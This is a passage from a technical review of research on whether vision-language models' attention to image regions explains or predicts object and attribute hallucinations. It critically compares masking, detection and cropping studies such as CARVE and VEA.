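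Another problem is that the annotated box may not contain all the evidence a model uses. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for the position of one object relative to another in 614 photographs. They replaced the visual tokens covering one of the objects, the target, with an average token that carried no information about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for drawing a box around the target fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on the relation between the objects fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Accuracy was 95.4% when they replaced the same number of random tokens instead. When they replaced the target and a border one token wide around it, accuracy fell to 89.7%.

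The border probably matters because the encoder had already copied information about the object into neighbouring tokens. The other object was also still visible, and its position in the frame may hint at the answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed no loss either, but that means little because its accuracy started at 24.8%, about what guessing among four options would give. The Qwen result shows that low attention to a box isn't proof that the model missed the evidence. Even when attention to the box is high, the model may have got the evidence elsewhere.

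### Invented objects

An invented object has no correct bounding box to compare with the model's attention. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, instead compared the total attention on the image for real and invented objects. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO photographs and used CHAIR to identify the invented objects. When the model named an object, its attention to the image peaked in layers 20 to 27. In those layers, they found no systematic difference in attention between real and invented objects. They report the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B in the supplement.

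This seems to conflict with the finding by Li, Liu and colleagues that LLaVA-1.5-7B usually gave the image less attention when it hallucinated. But they averaged over all layers, so both results could be right if the difference lies outside layers 20 to 27. Wang, Yang and colleagues have evidence against the idea that too little attention in those layers causes hallucination, but they compared total attention, which doesn't show whether it went to the right place.

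One study used the logit lens to read the attended patches as words. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the most-attended patches produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground that did not produce a matching word. A detection method based on this difference, using the three most-attended patches, flagged about 80% of invented objects. So an attended patch seemed to represent the invented object in at most about a fifth of cases.

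The researchers next masked the most-attended patches and had the model describe the image again. If the invented object disappeared, they attributed it to "visual uncertainty", an ambiguous region in the image. If it remained, they attributed it to a "contextual prior", an expectation about what usually appears in such a scene. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they attributed about twice as many invented objects to visual uncertainty as to contextual priors.

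In one example of visual uncertainty, the model hallucinated a handbag while attending to folds of clothing and small shadows. In an example of a contextual prior, it hallucinated a microwave in a kitchen while attending to a patch that the logit lens decoded as "vent". Masking that patch did not remove the microwave from the model's output.

The two-to-one ratio depends on a test with no reported control. A new description can leave out an object because the model words it differently. In another example, the description after masking dropped both an invented bicycle and a parked car. Masking random patches would show how often invented objects disappear anyway, and subtracting that rate would probably lower the share attributed to visual uncertainty.

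The other category, in which the invented object survives masking, has problems too. The most-attended patches may include attention sinks, and masking a sink would leave the object in place even if an ambiguous patch elsewhere had caused it. The object may also depend on the scene as a whole. If the model reports a microwave because it correctly recognises a kitchen, the error is partly visual even though no single patch is responsible.

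### Wrong attributes of real objects

Questions about attributes should offer a cleaner test, because the object has a location in the image. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three models questions such as whether a jacket is leather. They analysed 3,597 questions per model for which the correct answer was "no". The models answered "yes" to 32–47% of the questions about colour, 16–26% of those about material and 26–33% of those about state.

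The study asks whether language priors explain these errors. For each question, the researchers calculated the model's preference for "yes":

$$\delta = \ell(\text{yes}) - \ell(\text{no})$$

Here $\ell$ is the score for a word before softmax. They calculated this preference once with the photograph and once with a plain grey image, and used the second value to estimate the language prior. The prior hardly predicted which individual questions a model would get wrong, with correlations of 0.18 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.07 for InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

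The model's preference for "yes" when shown the photograph correlated with errors at 0.76 to 0.84, and the researchers interpret this as evidence that the visual signal is responsible. But a model with this preference answers "yes", which is always an error in these cases, so the strong correlation follows from the definition. For the same reason, none of the 278 cases in which the model preferred "yes" with the grey image but "no" with the photograph could have been a hallucination.

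The weak correlation for the prior is more informative, although it does not fully rule out language priors. Colours that the models favoured with the grey image had higher error rates on average (a correlation of 0.42 across 49 colour words), while for materials the correlation was only 0.03. The test also misses expectations that depend on recognising a scene, such as a kitchen or a street, because the grey image removes it.

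Zhang, Zhan and Wang distinguish two kinds of visual failure. For colour and state, the models leaned towards the right answer on average, but often by too little. For some materials, the evidence seemed to favour the wrong answer. The models wrongly answered "yes" in 44% of cases about rubber and 42% of cases about paper. The error rate for steel was initially 45.5%, but 18 of the 20 supposed errors involved objects that looked metallic. Removing the doubtful labels reduced the rate to 4.5%.

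The study locates the problem with materials in the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers applied the logit lens to every layer and divided the average preference for a word by its standard deviation across images. For difficult materials, this ratio fell from about 35 in layer 17 to below 0.9 in layer 36. They suggest that the model has usable visual evidence in the middle layers but converts it poorly into an answer. However, the ratio is also high when a layer gives almost the same preference for every image, which would reveal nothing about the material. A better test would be whether the middle layers separate rubber objects from other objects.

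The study did not measure attention, so it cannot show whether a model misread a jacket or correctly read the handbag next to it. This distinction matters most for colour. A model might say that a blue jacket is brown because it attended to a brown handbag, which would fit the attention explanation well, but the answer scores would be the same if it had misread the jacket.

### Misread regions and captured attention

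In *Beyond Attention Imbalance*, Lu, Suo and colleagues (2026) mapped LLaVA-1.5's attention in one middle layer onto images from POPE and described examples of two kinds of failure. In some hallucinations, the model attended to the right place but misidentified what was there. For example, it attended to the same bench whether the question was about a bench or a chair. In others, such as when it reported a toaster that wasn't there, its attention was concentrated on a compact but irrelevant area.

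The study does not report how often either pattern occurs, and the examples cannot provide an estimate. The researchers note that they designed some of the questions and labels in their larger set of examples to demonstrate the phenomenon. The chair example also depends on how we define the relevant region. If the image has no chair, the bench is a sensible place to check, and attending to it is not a mistake.

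The researchers connect the two patterns to the spatial frequencies of the model's internal signals. When the visual tokens' vectors are arranged as a grid, low frequencies represent gradual changes across the image and high frequencies represent sharp local ones. The researchers found that attention outputs had a smaller share of high-frequency energy than the input value vectors, and they suggest that the lost detail causes misreading. But attention computes a weighted average, which tends to smooth any signal. The loss could explain hallucinated answers only if it were greater for them than for correct ones, and this comparison does not separate the two.

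The researchers who studied captured attention did compare responses with and without hallucinations. When the model hallucinated, the queries from text tokens had less high-frequency energy in the middle and late layers. The researchers argue that such queries cannot match the right patches precisely, so sharp local details attract attention instead. As with attention entropy, the difference could also result from the model's uncertainty about the object.

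The proposed corrections give a reason to doubt that the patterns are separate. On POPE, sharpening the value vectors raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and smoothing the attention scores raised it by 0.8, but using both raised it by only 1.1. If each correction had fixed different errors, the combined gain should have been closer to 1.7.

### Which errors the attention explanation still covers

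The attention explanation is weakest for small text and for materials such as rubber, where the model probably has poor information about the right object. It also fits badly when masking every region the model attended to strongly doesn't remove an invented object from its answer.

The case for misdirected attention is stronger when something else in the image supplies the wrong answer. The added images did this in the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, and the folds of clothing in the handbag example may have done so too. Even then, a prior bias toward answering "handbag" may have directed the model's attention to whatever most resembled one. Masking the folds shows that they contributed to the answer, but not what drew attention to them.

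Attending to the wrong region may also explain some errors on questions about spatial relations, because a model has to combine evidence from at least two places in the image. *CREG* (2026) cites earlier work that links part of the difficulty of these questions to where models attend. However, *Grounding Isn't Knowing* limits this explanation, since it found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually gave the correct relation without the tokens that covered one of the objects.

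Colour questions about scenes with several similar objects would make a better test. A researcher could show a model a blue kite on the left and a red one on the right, ask for the colour of the left kite, and measure the model's attention within a box around each. If the model answers "red", the measurements would show whether it attended more to the red kite in that case. Repeating the question with two blue kites would show how often the model misreads the colour when there is no red kite to attend to.

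## Can attention patterns predict which answers are hallucinated?

Even if models usually attend to the evidence when they answer wrongly, small differences in attention might still predict which answers are hallucinated, and several groups have tried to detect them this way. Attention doesn't have to cause the errors for this to work, because a side effect of an error can also predict it.

The usual metric is again the AUROC, which here is the probability that a hallucination gets a higher risk score than a correct item. Published AUROCs for attention-based predictors range from chance (0.50) to above 0.90, sometimes for the same model.

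### Invented objects in captions

The best-known positive result is from *Devils in Middle Layers*. Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 MSCOCO photographs and collected 4,397 words for real objects and 1,842 for invented ones. For each word, they added up the attention on the image over layers 5 to 18:

$$S = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} M^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $M^{(\ell,h)}$ is the total attention weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives the visual tokens, and $H$ is the number of heads. Real objects had higher scores on average than hallucinated ones, and the score separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.74.

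Jiang and colleagues also trained a small classifier that took each head's total as a separate input. It reached 0.90 with either layers 5 to 18 or layers 0 to 4, and 0.84 with the last five layers. The early and late layers therefore also carry the information, although the simple sum works in the middle layers without training. A trained classifier's score can be inflated if objects from one photograph appear in both the training and the test data.

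An object's position in the caption could explain part of the result. When Jiang and colleagues stopped captions after 64 tokens, 8.0% of the objects mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 15.6% in full-length captions. If half the objects in a full caption come after that point, about 23% of those later objects would be hallucinated. The image's share of attention also shrinks as the text grows, so a low score may partly mean that the word came late.

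Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, avoided the automatic part of this shrinkage. They averaged the scores $s_{h,j}$ of the $n$ visual tokens before softmax:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{Hn}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in V} s_{h,j}$$

These scores don't have to sum to 1, so adding text does not by itself lower them. The researchers took about 3,000 object words from 500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions and sorted them by score into nine equal groups. About 28% of the words in the lowest-scoring group were hallucinated, compared with about 9% to 12% in the higher-scoring groups.

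Each group has roughly 330 words, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the score is a weak detector. If the other eight groups all had a rate of 11%, flagging the lowest group would catch about a quarter of the invented objects, and 72% of the flagged words would name objects that are in the image. Late words may also have low scores for reasons unrelated to the sum of the weights, so position remains a possible confounder.

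The average score also barely reflects where attention goes. Suppose all 576 visual tokens have a score of 1, and then the score of the one token that covers a kite rises to 6.4. The kite's share of the attention on the image rises from 0.2% to 28%, but the average score rises by only 0.009.

### A study with the opposite pattern

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *HALMES* that, over the words leading up to an invented object, attention to the image was lower in the early layers but higher in the middle and deep layers. This seems to contradict the result of Jiang and colleagues, but they examined the object word itself, while *HALMES* covers every caption word before it. Attention could be higher over those earlier words and still be lower at the step that produces the object.

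Caption length does not easily explain the higher attention in the middle layers. Hu and colleagues discarded real objects that came after the first invented one, so their hallucinated stretches probably tend to be longer. That should lower the image's share of attention.

The length of the earlier output may also explain their finding that the model relied less on that output before inventing an object. They measured reliance as the average attention weight per earlier word, which falls as the output grows if the total stays the same. If earlier words receive 10% of the attention in total, 20 words get an average of 0.5% each, while 80 words get 0.125% each.

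Hu and colleagues also found that attention became more dispersed just before the model mentioned a hallucinated object. Like *TokenPenalty*, they computed attention entropy over the whole input, including text, but *TokenPenalty* associated hallucination with low entropy. It is therefore unsettled whether hallucination goes with high or low entropy, even for measures that include the same kinds of token.

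### Saliency and attention drift

Some researchers argue that attention weights need to be combined with other information. In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient to measure saliency. In a caption by Qwen2-VL-7B, the attention maps looked alike for the correct word "wallpaper" and the hallucinated word "blue", but the saliency of the earlier output was high for "wallpaper" and dropped sharply for "blue".

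The researchers used this difference to filter words during generation, rejecting a candidate if its saliency was below 60% of the average for recent words. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 48.0% to 36.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 25.0% to 20.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Low saliency therefore probably helps somewhat to predict errors, although rejecting candidates at random would be a useful control. Because this saliency measures the influence of earlier words, the result provides little evidence about attention to the relevant region.

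*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* uses the change in the attention map from one layer to the next:

$$K_\ell = \sum_j p_{\ell,j}\,\ln\frac{p_{\ell,j}}{p_{\ell-1,j}}$$

Here $p_{\ell,j}$ is the share of layer $\ell$'s attention on the image that goes to visual token $j$. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, drift was larger for invented objects than for real ones, mainly in layers 8 to 16.

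Drift does not measure whether attention moved toward the relevant part of the image. Suppose the weights on four patches change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The drift is 1.17 whether the kite is in the first patch and attention moved away from it, or in the second and attention moved to it.

The detector, CADMP, is a small neural network that receives the drift between every pair of adjacent layers. It also receives the probability of the object word before and after the researchers grey out the 30% of the image with the highest attention. They split the data by photograph, which avoids the overlap between training and test images. The AUROC for invented objects in captions was as follows:

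| Information given to the detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.863 |
| Word probabilities before and after masking | 0.728 | 0.661 | 0.578 |
| Both | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.871 |

Drift provides nearly all of the detector's performance. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the largest drift in each sequence gave only 0.727 and the average drift gave 0.782, so the detector depends on the whole profile of changes. That profile might also reveal the word or its position, and models hallucinate some objects far more often than others. Comparing CADMP with a detector that uses only the word and its position would show how much attention adds.

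Accuracy is misleading here because most objects in the captions are real. For InternVL-2.5-4B, the probabilities before and after masking gave 88.0% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.578. A detector that called every object real would probably be about as accurate.

### The VLM Reliability Probe

The clearest negative result comes from the VLM Reliability Probe, which tests whether attention, internal vectors or repeated answers predict correctness in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) and *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describe overlapping versions of the work.

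The main analysis uses two measures of how focused attention is. Spatial entropy is the entropy of the attention over the image. The cluster count is the number of connected groups among the patches that make up the top 30% of the attention, minus one, so a map with a single focus scores 0. Neither measure uses the location of the object in question.

The researchers correlated these measures with correctness, coding right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0:

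| Measure | Correlation with correctness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster count | 0.001 | −0.034 to 0.036 |
| Spatial entropy | −0.012 | −0.047 to 0.024 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.429 | |

Agreement was the share of ten sampled answers to each question that matched the most common answer. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and agreement still explains only 18% of the variation in correctness (a correlation of 0.429).

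The two attention correlations come from 3,090 items: 1,000 questions from the adversarial version of POPE, 1,000 counting questions, 1,000 questions about spatial relations and 90 open-ended prompts. This total counts each question only once, although there were three models, so it is unclear how the researchers combined the models' results.

Mixing tasks can hide a relationship between entropy and correctness. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 87.4% of the POPE questions correctly but only 28.8% of the counting questions. If entropy and correctness correlated at −0.2 within each task, but entropy were about half a standard deviation higher on POPE, the correlation across both tasks would be zero. Mixing can also inflate a correlation. If answers to counting questions are both less consistent and less accurate, some of the 0.429 correlation reflects the difference between tasks.

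But mixing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because focus also failed on POPE alone, with AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.505 for the three models. Other analyses found some signal. A classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B's full attention maps from all 32 layers reached 0.725 on POPE. For PaliGemma, the best set of attention features accounted for 8% of the variation in correctness, a correlation of about 0.28. Mann and colleagues describe this as near random, but it is two-thirds of the correlation between answer agreement and correctness. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that simple measures of focus predicted almost nothing.

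Some of the reported values also need checking. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B's confidence in its answer predicted hallucinations barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. The drift study reports 0.79 for a similar measure on the same model and benchmark. POPE's adversarial questions are harder, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two papers on the Probe also give different AUROCs, 0.738 and 0.834, for what appears to be the same test of PaliGemma's internal vectors on the open-ended prompts.

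### Total attention during hallucination

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They averaged the total attention to the image over all layers and heads and found no significant drop during hallucination. The result was the same whether they measured only the latest text position or the latest 32.

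Averaging over all layers can hide a difference that occurs in only some of them. If total attention differed only in layers 5 to 18, the 14 layers that Jiang and colleagues used, averaging over all 32 layers would shrink the difference by more than half. An opposite difference in other layers, such as the one in *HALMES*, could cancel it entirely. A difference confined to layers 5 to 18 would also be consistent with *Same Attention, Different Truths*, which examined layers 20 to 27.

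Yu and colleagues found that in some heads, more attention to the tokens before the image, which include the system prompt, went with hallucination. A score combining all heads predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.82. They interpret the extra attention as reliance on language priors. But those tokens include the start of the text, a typical attention sink, so high attention there may instead mean that a head is contributing little.

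The AUROC of 0.82 is probably also too high, because the researchers weighted each head by how well it separated the same 2,000 samples they then used to calculate the score. If LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads varied independently and carried no information, this procedure would still give about 0.84. Real heads vary together, which reduces the inflation, and the researchers present the score as a diagnosis, not a working detector. Still, only a test on new samples could show how much of the signal is real.

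### Why necessary attention may not predict errors

One experiment in The Probe seems to conflict with its correlations. Masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is necessary for extracting information from the image, but that its pattern does not show whether the answer is right.

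These findings are compatible because attention becomes less useful for predicting a model's remaining errors as the model attends to the evidence more reliably. Suppose a model attends to the kite in each of 100 questions about kites but answers only 70 correctly, because some of the kites are too small or faded. Masking the kites would greatly reduce its accuracy, but we couldn't use attention to separate the 70 right answers from the 30 wrong ones, because it is the same in all of them.

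However, the masking experiment measures the drop in accuracy only against the original image. Masking a random 30% of the patches would probably lower accuracy too, and only the difference between the two drops would show how much the most-attended patches matter. Most answers also survived the masking, so either much of the evidence lay in other patches or the models did not need it.

Masking the most-attended part of the image to measure how much a word depends on it has also been a poor way to detect individual errors. In the drift study, the probability of the object word alone detected hallucinated objects with AUROCs of 0.715 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.636 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.618 for InternVL-2.5-4B. Adding the word's probability after masking raised the first two slightly, to 0.728 and 0.661, and lowered the third to 0.578.

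### Captions and yes/no questions

The same study offers the most direct explanation for the disagreement, because it tested one attention measure on different tasks. Each cell in the table below gives two AUROCs, the first for total attention on the image (the measure introduced by Jiang and colleagues) and the second for the probability the model gave its own output. The last two columns cover questions about whether an object is present.

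| Model | Captions | POPE | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.809 / 0.715 | 0.702 / 0.792 | 0.859 / 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.742 / 0.636 | 0.701 / 0.806 | 0.670 / 0.869 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.825 / 0.618 | 0.625 / 0.825 | 0.722 / 0.890 |

Attention predicted hallucinations better than probability did for captions in all three models, but probability was better for yes/no questions in five of six comparisons. Studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they tested captions or yes/no answers.

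This may be because visual information takes a different route in each task. In a caption, the model has to produce the object's name, so it would naturally draw on the image just before that word. A yes/no question already contains the name, so the visual evidence may reach the answer through the question's tokens. Most of the interference in Huynh and colleagues' experiments took a similar indirect route. Measuring attention only at the answer would then miss much of the visual evidence. Position in the caption could also favour attention as a predictor, since a one-word answer has no equivalent.

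Questions about absent objects also complicate the prediction. When a model is asked about a chair, concentrated attention may mean that it has found one or that it has mistaken a bench for one. Concentrated attention would then predict right answers in the half of POPE where the object is present and wrong answers in the half where it is absent, and the two effects could cancel. Mann and colleagues likewise suggest that the relationship reverses between types of question, though their examples don't establish this. They describe right answers with scattered attention as mostly responses to questions such as "Is this a rainy day?", which POPE doesn't include.

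A detector for yes/no questions can also beat chance just by recognising which answer the model gave. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 450 of 500 questions about present objects and to 150 of 500 about absent ones. A quarter of its "yes" answers are wrong, compared with an eighth of its "no" answers, so a detector that used only the answer would reach an AUROC of 0.59. Attention maps could easily reveal the answer, so some of the signal that trained classifiers find on POPE may reflect which answer was given rather than whether it was correct.

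### What a fair test would hold fixed

For captions, a fair test would compare the same word from the same model at similar positions in the caption. A researcher could collect captions that mention a chair, half of them for photographs without one, and check whether attention still distinguishes the hallucinated chairs from the real ones. The researcher would have to choose the layers, heads and weights using other photographs.

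For questions, the test should use one task at a time and ask about visible objects, so that the relevant region exists. It should compare only cases where the model gave the same answer. For example, a researcher could take all the replies that a kite is red and compare the attention inside the kite's box when the reply is right and when it is wrong. Removing attention sinks first would keep them from dominating the result. Ge and colleagues found a link between entropy and accuracy in one model on one task, which meets part of this standard, but entropy doesn't show whether attention was on the relevant text.

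Measuring the total attention, its concentration and its share inside the box on the same answers would show which of them predicts hallucinations. A useful measure should also predict them better than the model's own uncertainty does. On AMBER, a benchmark with separate questions about objects, attributes and relations, CADMP scored 0.808 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors about attributes, compared with 0.790 for the model's output uncertainty alone. The gap was much larger for relations, at 0.731 against 0.554. Attention may add the most for relations because they typically depend on evidence in more than one place.

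## Does removing, enlarging or highlighting part of the image correct the answer?

If visual noise causes wrong answers, removing it should correct some of them. Researchers can easily test this by editing the image and asking the question again. Accuracy usually rises, but most edits change several things at once. If the question is about a kite, cropping the photograph to the kite removes the background, but it also spreads the kite over more visual tokens, may give the model pixels it didn't receive from the full image, and shows the model where the answer is.

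### Cropping by hand

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested crops on 4,370 TextVQA questions for which people had drawn a box around the answer. They cut out the smallest square containing the box, enlarged it to the model's input size, and gave it to the model together with the original image. Accuracy rose most for small text:

| Model | Box under 0.5% of the image | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
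|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% → 55.8% | 19.6% → 52.0% | 36.3% → 45.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% → 70.0% | 47.7% → 65.4% | 50.7% → 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% → 75.6% | 72.8% → 81.3% | 69.2% → 71.7% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are more accurate before any cropping. In tests by Ge and colleagues, the small Qwen3-VL-4B answered 81.8% of TextVQA questions correctly without a crop.

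Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues conclude that small size causes the difficulty. Their experiment shows that cropping causes the improvement, but cropping changes more than size. If size were the only problem, the three groups should have been about equally easy after cropping, but LLaVA-1.5 did much better on the small text than on the large text. Small boxes probably contain little besides the answer, while a large one may contain a whole poster, so cropping to a small box nearly reveals the answer.

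The change in resolution is also large. In a TextVQA image of average size (954 by 818 pixels), a box covering 0.5% of the area is about 62 pixels wide. LLaVA-1.5 normally reduces such a box to about three visual tokens, but the crop keeps its full 62-pixel width and spreads it over 576 tokens. The original image stays in the input, so the crop adds a clean copy of the evidence without removing any of the clutter.

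### Cropping by attention

ViCrop, from the same study, replaces the human's box with the model's attention. One version starts from relative attention, which is the model's attention map for the question divided by its map for a generic instruction. It slides windows of several sizes over this relative map and finds the position with the highest total attention for each size. From these, it picks the window whose total most exceeds the totals at neighbouring positions, which avoids windows that are far too small or too large. The model then answers from both the original image and the enlarged window.

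Automatic cropping raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%. Hand-made crops raised it from 47.1% to 63.9% on the annotated questions, so automatic cropping achieved a little under half of that gain. On V\*, automatic cropping raised accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3%, but about three-quarters of this gain depended on computing attention separately for high-resolution blocks of the photograph. When attention was computed on the shrunken photograph instead, accuracy reached only 47.6%. A model may therefore need more pixels even to find a small object.

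The choice of region matters too, because enlarging an arbitrary part of the image does not help. *Look Where It Counts* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.4% of questions about attributes correctly without a crop, 71.4% with a random crop and 68.7% with a crop of the centre. Accuracy was 85.2% with the crop that had the sharpest signal peak and 67.8% with the crop that had the weakest.

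### CARVE, step by step

Ge and colleagues, whose correlation study linked clutter to attention entropy, built a method called CARVE (Contrastive Attention Refinement for Visual Enhancement) to remove the noise. It works as follows:

1. The model processes the image with the question, and CARVE records attention maps from layers 20 to 25.
2. The model processes the same image with the generic instruction, and CARVE records the maps again.
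3. CARVE divides the first map by the second, patch by patch, after adding a small constant to the second.
4. It adds up the resulting maps over layers and, in one version, over the words of the answer, with more weight on later words.
5. It keeps the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, and selects the connected regions with the highest totals, usually between one and three.
6. It masks everything else, crops the image to what remains and enlarges it.
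7. The model answers the question from the edited image alone.

The best version uses only the maps from the last word of the answer. Its results for two models were:

| Model | TextVQA | V\* | POPE | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.0% → 81.9% | 50.8% → 59.7% | 87.0% → 89.7% | 75.0% → 78.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.8% → 58.2% | 38.7% → 66.5% | 83.6% → 89.0% | 71.5% → 78.2% |

These net gains hide some losses. On V\*, CARVE corrected 30 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 94 wrong answers but spoiled 13 of its 97 right ones.

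The gain on POPE is hard to interpret because cropping would make the model more likely to answer "no" whether or not the object is present. If a photograph of a kitchen contains no fork, there is no relevant region to keep, but cropping out most of the kitchen removes context that suggests a fork and objects that could be mistaken for one. Separate error rates for present and absent objects would make the gain easier to interpret.

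The choice of layers made a large difference. Maps from layers 10 to 15 left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy unchanged, at 75.0% on TextVQA and 87.0% on POPE. This is odd, because a badly chosen mask should remove some of the evidence and lower accuracy. It would make sense if the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each setting, since the most lenient threshold keeps the whole image. The paper gives the threshold for some additional benchmarks but not for the main comparison. If the researchers tuned it on the test questions, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

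### Does the division remove noise?

CARVE divides by the generic map because, in its theory, that map estimates the noise factor in each attention weight. But the map was nearly flat on average, and dividing by a flat map removes no noise because it does not change which patches rank highest.

The constant makes this worse. The formula is

$$\hat A_j = \frac{A_j(q)}{A_j(q') + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

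where $q$ is the question and $q'$ the generic instruction. Ge and colleagues note that the formula isolates relevance only when the noise factor is much larger than $\lambda$. But if the weights on 256 visual tokens sum to 1, their average is 0.004, about a thirteenth of $\lambda$. Suppose a noisy patch has five times the average weight in the generic map. Dividing by the generic weight alone would reduce its score by 80% relative to an average patch, but with $\lambda$ added the reduction is only 22%. With 1,024 tokens, it is 7%. Rescaling the maps first, for instance to an average of 1, would solve this, but neither the main text nor the appendix mentions doing so.

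The ablations test the division directly. On 500 TextVQA questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75.0% without masking, 78.6% with a mask from the question's map alone, 78.4% when the researchers subtracted the generic map, and 82.0% when they divided by it. If the generic map were perfectly flat, all three masks would be practically the same. Subtraction performed about as well as the question's map alone, but with division the model answered 17 more questions correctly.

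One possible reason is that a few tokens, such as attention sinks, have large weights in the generic map. If a sink has a weight of 0.05, adding $\lambda$ gives a denominator of 0.10, about twice that of an ordinary patch, so the sink's score falls by about half relative to the patch's. Rescaling the maps could also explain the difference. Division made little difference on other benchmarks. Compared with using the question's map alone, it gave one more correct answer out of 2,500 on ChartQA and four more out of 2,017 on ScienceQA.

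There is also a simpler way to understand the ratio, which doesn't need a noise factor. In models that receive the image before the text, the visual tokens have the same keys whatever the question. For a single head, and without the constant, the ratio is then

$$\frac{A_j(q)}{A_j(q')} = C\,\exp\left(\frac{(u-u')\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the head's query vectors in the two runs and $C$ is the same for every patch. The ratio is high for patches that match the question better than they match the generic instruction. This could make it useful for finding the kite even if the generic map has nothing to do with clutter.

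### Highlighting without enlargement

CARVE masks and enlarges in the same step, and its ablations do not separate the two. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues introduce a method that leaves the image's size alone, called Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA). It averages the attention maps of the layers that locate evidence best. If a patch scores more than ten times as high as every neighbour, VEA replaces its score with the neighbours' average, which probably removes many attention sinks. It then smooths the map into a mask with values $m$ between 0 and 1 and dims each pixel $I$:

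$$\hat I = \left(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m\right) I$$

With the chosen setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, pixels where $m$ is 0 keep half their brightness.

VEA raised the average share of exactly correct answers across four tasks by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points for all eight models tested. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. Just telling the models to attend to the evidence changed the average by less than one percentage point. The gains from VEA cannot come from higher resolution, so they are good evidence that models sometimes fail to use information they already have.

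The gains are weaker evidence that visual noise caused the errors. Dimming the background reduces its contrast but also marks where the answer is. The main comparison doesn't include highlighting a random region, which would have revealed any general effect of dimming. The attention maps for the LLaVA and InternVL models also came from Qwen2.5-VL because of a memory problem. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore shows how much that model benefits from Qwen2.5-VL's attention rather than its own.

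### Less noise or more resolution?

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiDe* that zooming helps mainly by removing the background. They used the annotated boxes in V\* to mask more and more of the background without changing the image's resolution, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily. Enlarging the whole image did not consistently help, and it sometimes lowered accuracy on questions about several objects. Trimming the blank areas after masking improved accuracy further, while adding more blank padding reduced it. Even tokens from blank areas may therefore interfere, as we would expect if they take some of the attention weight.

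Enlarging the whole image gives the kite more tokens, but the background's tokens increase by the same factor. Enlarging a crop of the kite also increases its share of the visual tokens.

In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026), a different group, Ge, Li and colleagues, separated the causes of error for individual questions. They gave a model a photograph at reduced resolution, then added a crop of the annotated region taken from the original file. They selected the wrong answers that this crop corrected but a crop of a random region did not. For each one, they then tried changes that supply only part of what the crop provides. The table shows how many of these errors each change corrected on V\* and ZoomBench, another benchmark of small details, with the figure for a random region in brackets. It covers photographs reduced to half their pixels or fewer.

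| Change | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the region's existing tokens | 4% (1%) | 9% (4%) | 8% (1%) |
| Delete all other visual tokens | 13% (7%) | 21% (14%) | 25% (14%) |
| Mask the background | 23% (9%) | 38% (15%) | 32% (15%) |
| Add a crop of the reduced image, not enlarged | 20% (2%) | 27% (4%) | 21% (2%) |
| Add the same crop, enlarged | 67% (1%) | 65% (2%) | 74% (2%) |

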